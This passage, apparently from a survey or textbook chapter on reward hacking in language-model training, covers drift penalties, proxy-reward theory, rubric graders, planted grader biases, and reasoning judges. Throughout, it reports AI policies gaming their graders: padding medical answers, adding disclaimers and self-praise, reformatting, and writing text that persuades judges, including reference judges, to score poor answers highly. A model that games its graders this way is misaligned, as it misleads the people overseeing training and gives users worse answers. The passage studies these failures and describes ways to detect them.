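This matters for holistic evaluators because a model can raise its score on most prompts by exploiting a judge's general preference for polished, confident prose. A judge that replaces many narrow errors with one broad preference could produce more gaming while making fewer mistakes. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to their checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting policies differed in true accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

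### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers can make odd behaviour costly by penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as the reward minus a weight, here called λ, times the drift. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the policy's responses of

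log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model).

Training programs often calculate the penalty one token at a time. If the starting model gave a token a 1% chance and the policy gives it 50%, the penalty for that token is λ × log 50, or about 3.9λ.

This penalty acts much like the manipulation cost in the earlier model. Suppose the length of the starting model's responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Shifting the whole curve by d costs λd²/(2s²). This is the earlier ½cd², with c = λ/s², so inflation becomes

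w²/c = w²s²/λ.

A feature that varies three times as much between responses as another is nine times as easy to shift, and at the same weight it adds nine times as much inflation. In this simple case, doubling λ halves the inflation from every feature, so it reduces gaming without moving it elsewhere.

But unlike manipulation costs, which fall on faking, the drift penalty applies to anything unusual for the starting model, including honest improvement. Under the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so two responses with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. If one in eight of the starting model's accepted answers to a prompt relied on a trick, one in eight still does after training, whatever the value of λ. Li and colleagues use this result as a baseline.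 Actual training differs because it takes limited steps with shared weights, often with little or no penalty.

The penalty can also fail when a few responses earn enormous rewards. Suppose the starting model writes a certain response once in a million times, and a faulty reward model gives it 10,000 points. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10 points. The policy's drift from the starting model is only about 0.006, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten responses. The other 99.9% of its output need not change.

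Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the starting model's rewards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from that model. If the extremes come from errors in the reward, true quality may not improve. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on drift can raise true quality without limit.

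The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found a response that would add only about 0.02 points to the average reward if the policy used it 1% of the time, at a drift of 13.35. A bounded score, such as a judge's 0 to 9, also rules out the extreme case. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so their reassuring result may not apply.

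Results are mixed on how much it helps to penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and true reward at a given drift was no higher. Liu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve their results. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), however, training without the penalty sometimes went wrong quickly, while well-tuned training with it stayed stable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that restraining the gradients that training follows worked better than either keeping the penalty or dropping it.

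### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

A penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the reward still determines the direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that include only some of the qualities people value. They give the example of a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100.

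Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two levels at 7, for a total of 16, and that no level can fall below zero. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system might pass through a point where all four levels are 5 and the total peaks at 20. But it keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, even though the reward rose throughout.

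A reward that also counted diversity would end with three levels of about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3. This broader reward does better than both the narrower one and the starting point, even though community well-being still falls to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study systems that optimize a reward that omits some of the qualities people care about. They prove that if such a system settles into a stable state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum, much as a teacher neglects whatever the test leaves out. They assume that more of each quality is always better, that the qualities compete for resources, and that the system eventually maximizes the reward.

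They also prove that the harm has no limit under two conditions. First, for any level of overall value, the achievable states at or above that level must be bounded, so that no quality can rise or fall forever while the result stays acceptable. Second, an omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, leaving even one quality out of the reward eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, so broadening the reward isn't enough unless it becomes complete.

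People can guarantee improvement for a while by regularly changing the reward to cover the qualities where effort currently adds most value. This requires the system to waste no resources and to change the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the example, people would change the reward once all four qualities reached 5.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They called a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

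In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a given room or never does. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning just the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.

Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true measure, so the two measures rank these strategies in opposite order.

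Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models sample their words, so by this standard a richer reward model can still be hacked unless it is perfect. If the policy must come from a finite list, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

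Under this very strict definition, a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a useful one needs a threshold for true reward, below which hacking has occurred. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee, but it gives little indication of how much gaming a particular reward model will produce.

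### How true reward rises and falls with drift

Gao and colleagues measured this amount. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference instead of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the reference model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the reference model.

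Let D be the square root of the drift. They found that true reward, as measured by the reference model, followed

R = D(α − βD) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = D(α − β log D) for reinforcement learning.

Here α governs the early gains and β the later losses, and both are fitted to the results. For best-of-n sampling, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, the drift is 5.91 and D, its square root, is 2.43. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true reward would be about 1.25, almost exactly its peak. At n = 60,000, D would be 3.16 and the reward would have fallen to 1.16. Halving β would raise the reward at n = 60,000 to 2.16 and move the peak to a much larger D.

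Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased, so the policy reached a higher peak after drifting further. This looks like a reduction in gaming, not just relocation. But each proxy learned from the reference model's labels, so the experiment could not detect the reference model's own errors about what people want.

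Random error alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy would be real, so true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The same problem probably explains why the DeBERTa essay grader rewarded repetition.

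Their reinforcement-learning formula also suggests that if a developer divides the same total distance D into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the final reward rises by βD log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### What later work has revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, and Gao and colleagues' second formula fitted those results well too. Correcting the objective for length did not relieve the problem and may have made it worse. This would be expected if some of the gaming had moved from length to other features, though the finding doesn't show which ones.

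Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of more preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The drift a developer can safely allow grows with log M, so doubling the data allows only about 0.7 more drift.

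The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, though a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they have not tested the rule in full policy training.

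The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and found nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward in both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader at similar rates, although the larger ones did better work overall. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger policies hacked less, especially with a better reward, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the best case.

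*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) confirms that larger evaluators help. The study used LLM judges of different sizes to train policies to write stories. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But judges that reasoned first usually produced worse policies, although they were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. With one such judge, the policy's rating from a separate reference model peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run.

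## Training against a list of criteria

The reward models and judges in these experiments mostly gave each response a single overall score. A developer can instead have an LLM grader apply a rubric written for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the results into a reward by dividing the weight of the criteria a response meets by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

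Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The policy receives the prompt but not the rubric.

One of their rubrics grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula puts the total need at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table scores two invented answers on shortened versions of the rubric's seven criteria, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues' training. The short answer recommends about 150 mEq because rapid correction is dangerous, while the long answer discusses the case thoroughly but never names a dose.

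| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total need | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | no | yes |
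| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 3.6/5.3 = 0.68 |

The long answer earns the higher reward, although only the short one answers the question.

### Why rubrics seemed harder to game

A judge that gives one overall score can reward tone, length or layout without anyone noticing. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" leaves less room for that. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that breaking quality into checkable requirements limits what a policy can exploit, and *Chasing the Tail* proposes rubrics as a remedy for reward models that cannot tell excellent responses from very good ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* still described rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than holistic reward models in November 2026. A rubric also spreads the weight over many features, which reduces total inflation in the earlier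 model as long as none is much easier to fake than the rest.

Early results favored training with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with doctor-written grading criteria. In one comparison, a policy trained on overall scores from 1 to 10 reached 23.9%, and one whose grader also saw a rubric reached 35.9%. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also found that training with human-written rubrics beat training on an LLM judge's overall scores on every benchmark it used.

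But HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy checklists would also do well on it. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on multiple-choice science questions. Those gains are better evidence of real improvement, but they were much smaller.

### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how reliable rubrics remain during training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of prompts (medical or science) and grader (weak or strong). They compared both graders with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

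Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel models rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

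The measure is cautious in one respect, because a credit counts as false only if every panel model rejects it. However, the share can also rise because real improvements are running out, so that errors make up more of the new credits. Training with the weak grader did improve the policy overall. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

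An LLM sorted the 53,447 false credits by the kind of mistake the grader made. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, for instance by giving two of the three required symptoms. In 35%, the grader credited something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the required claim.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Better grading reduced this kind of gaming without changing its form. But the categories describe only the logic of each mistake, so they would not show whether gaming had moved from one subject or writing style to another. They also leave out any gaming that fooled the panel. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, the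 strong grader was about as accurate as the panel's members, so some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's.

### What the rubric leaves out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained under the strong grader. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

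The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the average ratings on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Own prompts, untrained | Own prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
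| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should contain, but much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

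After training, responses met 42.5% of inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 26% to 60%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria also made more claims and more false claims. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same, so the additional errors came mainly from making more claims.

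These are correlations from one training run per setting, and the instructions given to the judges without the rubric may have widened the gap by lowering their ratings of the trained policy. Those judges were told to lower the correctness rating according to the number of false claims, to mark down padding, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

Their verdict also doesn't show that an overall judgement resists gaming. These judges are useful as a reference because nobody had trained a policy against them. If a developer used them as the reward, the policy would start to learn to produce whatever they overrate, as policies did with the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would train one policy on the rubric and another on the overall judgement, then compare both using an evaluator that neither was trained against.

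The strong grader helped with this problem too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But false credits had fallen about sevenfold, so much of the remaining decline in medicine probably came from what the rubric left out. Since then, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has proposed omitting random criteria from the rubric at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) has proposed repairing the rubric before training.

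### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign, the self-internalisation gap, that needs only the policy and the rubric.

They first give the policy the rubric as part of its instructions and have it write ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average, per token, of

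log(probability without the rubric ÷ probability with the rubric).

If a token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, its contribution is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it.

The method works because models do well when they can read the rubric. On medical prompts, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak grader never scored above about 0.38 without seeing it. Responses written with the rubric visible therefore make a good training target, and their quality stayed stable throughout training.

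Under the weak grader, the gap narrowed at first, then levelled off or widened partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The training reward kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. For three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

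This makes the gap an easy way to detect a grader's mistakes, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end because the policy was learning to meet the rubric's criteria. But those criteria were flawed, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in newer models but explains it differently. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage, which uses detailed criteria for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, which uses criteria that a group of doctors agreed on to judge whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900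 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long response.

The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easier points, as the long answer about bicarbonate did. Reminding a patient to drink water may earn as much as deciding correctly whether they need an ambulance, and the policy can produce the reminder far more easily. Applicants in the earlier model moved towards fluent prose for the same reason, because its weight was high relative to the effort needed to manipulate it.

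The researchers saw this incentive before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained policies with the criteria combined in different ways.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
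| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each paying only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone was not the problem. Having the grader read the whole list and give one score worked much better than adding up separate verdicts on the same criteria, so in this case the more holistic reading did less damage in training. In science, however, an overall score and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

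A failure clause cancels the credit for a whole group if the response makes a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues also found that dropping their criteria about common mistakes left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, though they suspect these LLM-written criteria were too vague to matter. Both results suggest that adding a few penalties will do little to correct the imbalance between inclusion and avoidance.

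But the best alternative to the weighted sum recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The policy trained on the rewritten groups still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's, because meeting more groups increased the reward. Some of the remaining loss could well come from things that no criterion covers, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue.

The same experiments also cast doubt on using judges without a rubric as a reference. On medical prompts, both judges tested preferred the untrained model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs, GPT-5.6-luna in 94%). On science prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In creative and practical writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The verdict on whether a rubric has made a model worse can therefore depend on the subject and the judge.

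### Research plans that experts preferred

Human experts have also judged a policy trained on rubrics, with a more favourable result. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write research plans, using criteria that another model extracted from published papers. The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals, three experts to a goal, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their assessments.

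The setup included several protections against gaming. Plans over 750 words incurred a penalty. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. In a test with a smaller policy, removing the guidelines from the reward cut the share of criteria met from 29.7% to 19.8%. That comparison favours the full reward, though, because the judge that measured the result also applied the guidelines.

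Even so, the gains were uneven. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for thoroughness and likely results, but found them clearer in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%. During training, the plans' cost-effectiveness scores rose under the grader but fell under a stronger judge. After about step 120, the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge, as later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts' verdict shows that rubric training can bring real improvement if it stops in time, but doesn't show what further training would have done.

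### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a grader's habits a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. The reward was

clean score + α × bias bonus,

where an LLM judge gave the clean score from a rubric, and a second judge set the bonus to 1 if the response showed a chosen habit and 0 otherwise. In the main runs α was 0.5. The researchers could then see how much of any gain came from the habit.

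They tested four habits separately: using certain words, adding kind wishes, praising one's own answer, and following a particular layout. For each habit, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy once on medical questions and once on an instruction-following task. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the habit, and the total reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were kind wishes in the instruction-following task and the layout in medicine, perhaps because the policy produced such responses too rarely for training to reinforce them.

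The policy picked up some habits much sooner than others. It took up kind wishes in medical answers by about step 68, but self-praise only by about step 460 in medicine and step 478 in the instruction task. Habits took hold sooner if they already tended to appear in good responses early in training, because rewarding those responses also reinforced the habits. The odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones.

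How quickly a habit spread after that seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked directly, the model produced the special layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other habits, and the layout spread more slowly. Doubling the bonus for the layout made it appear earlier but barely changed how fast it spread. The difficulty of gaming a grader thus seems to include both finding a trick and carrying it out. If a grader's remaining biases are hard to find, a short training run may end before the policy discovers them. But the experiment rewarded only one habit at a time, so it doesn't show whether a policy switches to another trick when one stops working.

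The damage also varied with the type of bonus. Medical training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. The clean score itself comes from an LLM judge, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for when gaming begins. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, then narrows down the period in which they changed. Its estimates came within 20 steps of the reference date on average. Simpler monitors, which judged a few samples from fixed points in training, missed the gaming in three of the six runs. The comparison covered only runs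 with gaming, so it does not measure the false alarm rate. All the planted habits also left visible traces in the text.

Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit a similar bias without anyone intending it. GPT-4o marked the policy's answers against reference answers, using a long prompt full of examples and rules for special cases. On 150 questions from outside the training set, it judged 31.3% of the trained policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. Reformatting the untrained model's answers without changing their content raised the share judged correct from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su then switched to a five-line prompt that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. But the problem had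 appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so the shorter prompt may not be the reason.

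## Training against a grader that reasons

A developer can give a grader a rubric, or have the grader reason in writing about what matters before it scores. Researchers call this second kind of grader a generative or reasoning reward model. The one in *Think-RM* (2025) reads a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning, and then names the better response. A non-reasoning grader outputs only the score or verdict.

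A judge that reasons is more sensitive to context because it can change its criteria from one prompt to the next. In *RM-R1* (2025), the reward model first writes a rubric for each conversation, or its own solution if the question is about maths or code, and checks the responses against that. Such a judge could detect that a long, thorough answer never gives the bicarbonate dose a doctor asked for. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that reasoning first made judgements more accurate in many subjects, though it takes more computing.

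### Small judges trained to copy a large one

Liu and colleagues tested how reliable such judges are when used in training. In place of human judges, they used a "gold standard" model, GPT-OSS-120B, the same large model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong rubric grader. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate its scoring.

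The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning as well as its score. They then practised on their own for a reward of

1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)²/81,

so a score three points off earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

Because policies in early trials had produced responses designed to win high scores, Liu and colleagues told every judge to look for such responses and treat them as very poor. Each judge then supplied the rewards for three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals, the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

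### Judges that give only a score

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the starting model at four strengths, and none prevented it.

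Giving the largest non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold standard, raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against this judge still gamed it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with school maths problems that have an answer key. The judges saw a solution and immediately said whether its final answer was right. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps.

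| Size of judge | Answers accepted, before | Answers accepted, after | Answers correct, before | Answers correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, a better result for larger judges than Liu and colleagues found. But these runs lasted at most 250 steps, compared with 1,200 in Liu and colleagues' study, so they may have ended before the largest judge failed. Training this small policy on the answer key itself also produced no clear gain, so the judge is not the only reason accuracy stayed flat in the last row.

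### Judges that reason first

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at the two scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the smaller of these judges. The policy had learned to write text that persuaded judges to give high scores without doing what the user had asked. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times, adding rules against this pattern, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

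The responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons, which put an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's difficult questions, where its responses were compared with o3-mini's, the policy won only 39.1%.

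A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also relied on persuading the judge. With Arena-Hard's correction for style, it won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult questions. Without the correction, it won 99.2% and 97.2%, so adjusting for style removed only a small part of the advantage.

### Why the two scores agreed

The gap between the training score and the reference score closed because the policy fooled both judges. Write P for the training judge's average score, R for the reference judge's and Q for true quality, again with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The true gap has two parts:

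G = [(P₁ − P₀) − (R₁ − R₀)] + [(R₁ − R₀) − (Q₁ − Q₀)].

A researcher who relies on the reference judge measures only the first bracket and misses the second, which is how much the policy has gamed that judge.

Suppose that the training score, the reference score and true quality all start at 5 out of 9. Training raises the training score to 9 and the reference score to 8.5, while true quality falls to 1. The measured gap is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, but the true gap is 4 + 4 = 8. If the reference score had fallen to 2 instead, the measured gap would have been 4 + 3 = 7 and the researcher would have stopped the run, although the policy would have been just as bad in both cases.

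In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gaming therefore moved beyond visible features to responses that the reference judge rewarded, where the usual comparison could not detect it. A person could detect it easily, because the policy used the same strategy in every response they inspected. But a reference judge can sometimes detect gaming of a reasoning judge, as it did in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment.

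Reasoning may still have made the judge harder to game. The policy took at least 700 steps, roughly three days of a five-day run, to find a strategy that worked well. Policies also reached high training scores sooner against a judge that reasoned briefly than against one that reasoned at medium length. A shorter run might have ended before the policy found the strategy, but it would also have ended before most of the rise in the gold-standard score.

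### What had to be in place

The gold-standard score kept rising only under certain conditions. The table compares judges by how they learned to reason and how closely they agreed with the gold standard on ordinary responses.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Did the gold-standard score reveal gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, score only | 87.8 | yes |
| 14 billion, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | yes |
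| 4 billion, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | no |
| 8 billion, copied long reasoning | 89.3 | no |
| 4 billion, did not copy reasoning | 85.1 | yes |
| 8 billion, did not copy reasoning | 86.0 | yes |
| 8 billion, copied medium reasoning | 86.0 | partly |
| 8 billion, copied brief reasoning | 79.9 | yes |

Long reasoning averaged 982 tokens, medium 200 and brief 43. The judges that did not copy reasoning still reasoned before scoring, but they learned only from the gold standard's scores.

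Agreement does not explain these results, because the judge with the highest agreement was visibly gamed and two 4-billion-parameter judges with almost the same agreement led to opposite outcomes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns more from the gold standard's reasoning than from its scores alone. It is also possible that a judge that copies this reasoning copies its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the gold standard. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Copying cannot fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and none of the judges had learned from it.

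The judge's size and the starting policy also affected the results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold-standard score declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. An off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had not been trained on the gold standard's judgements brought little improvement. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the Llama policy's level. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

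A developer recreates the conditions in which the check failed by copying a strong model to make a cheap judge, training a policy against that judge, and then using the strong model to check the policy.

### Weaknesses that judges share

Problems with known answers let researchers measure a shared weakness without trusting any judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

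Zhou then showed the answers to judges not used in training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Larger model from the same family, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |

The policy never received feedback from the last three judges, yet its wrong answers became more convincing to all three. A reference judge from another company therefore offers only partial protection.

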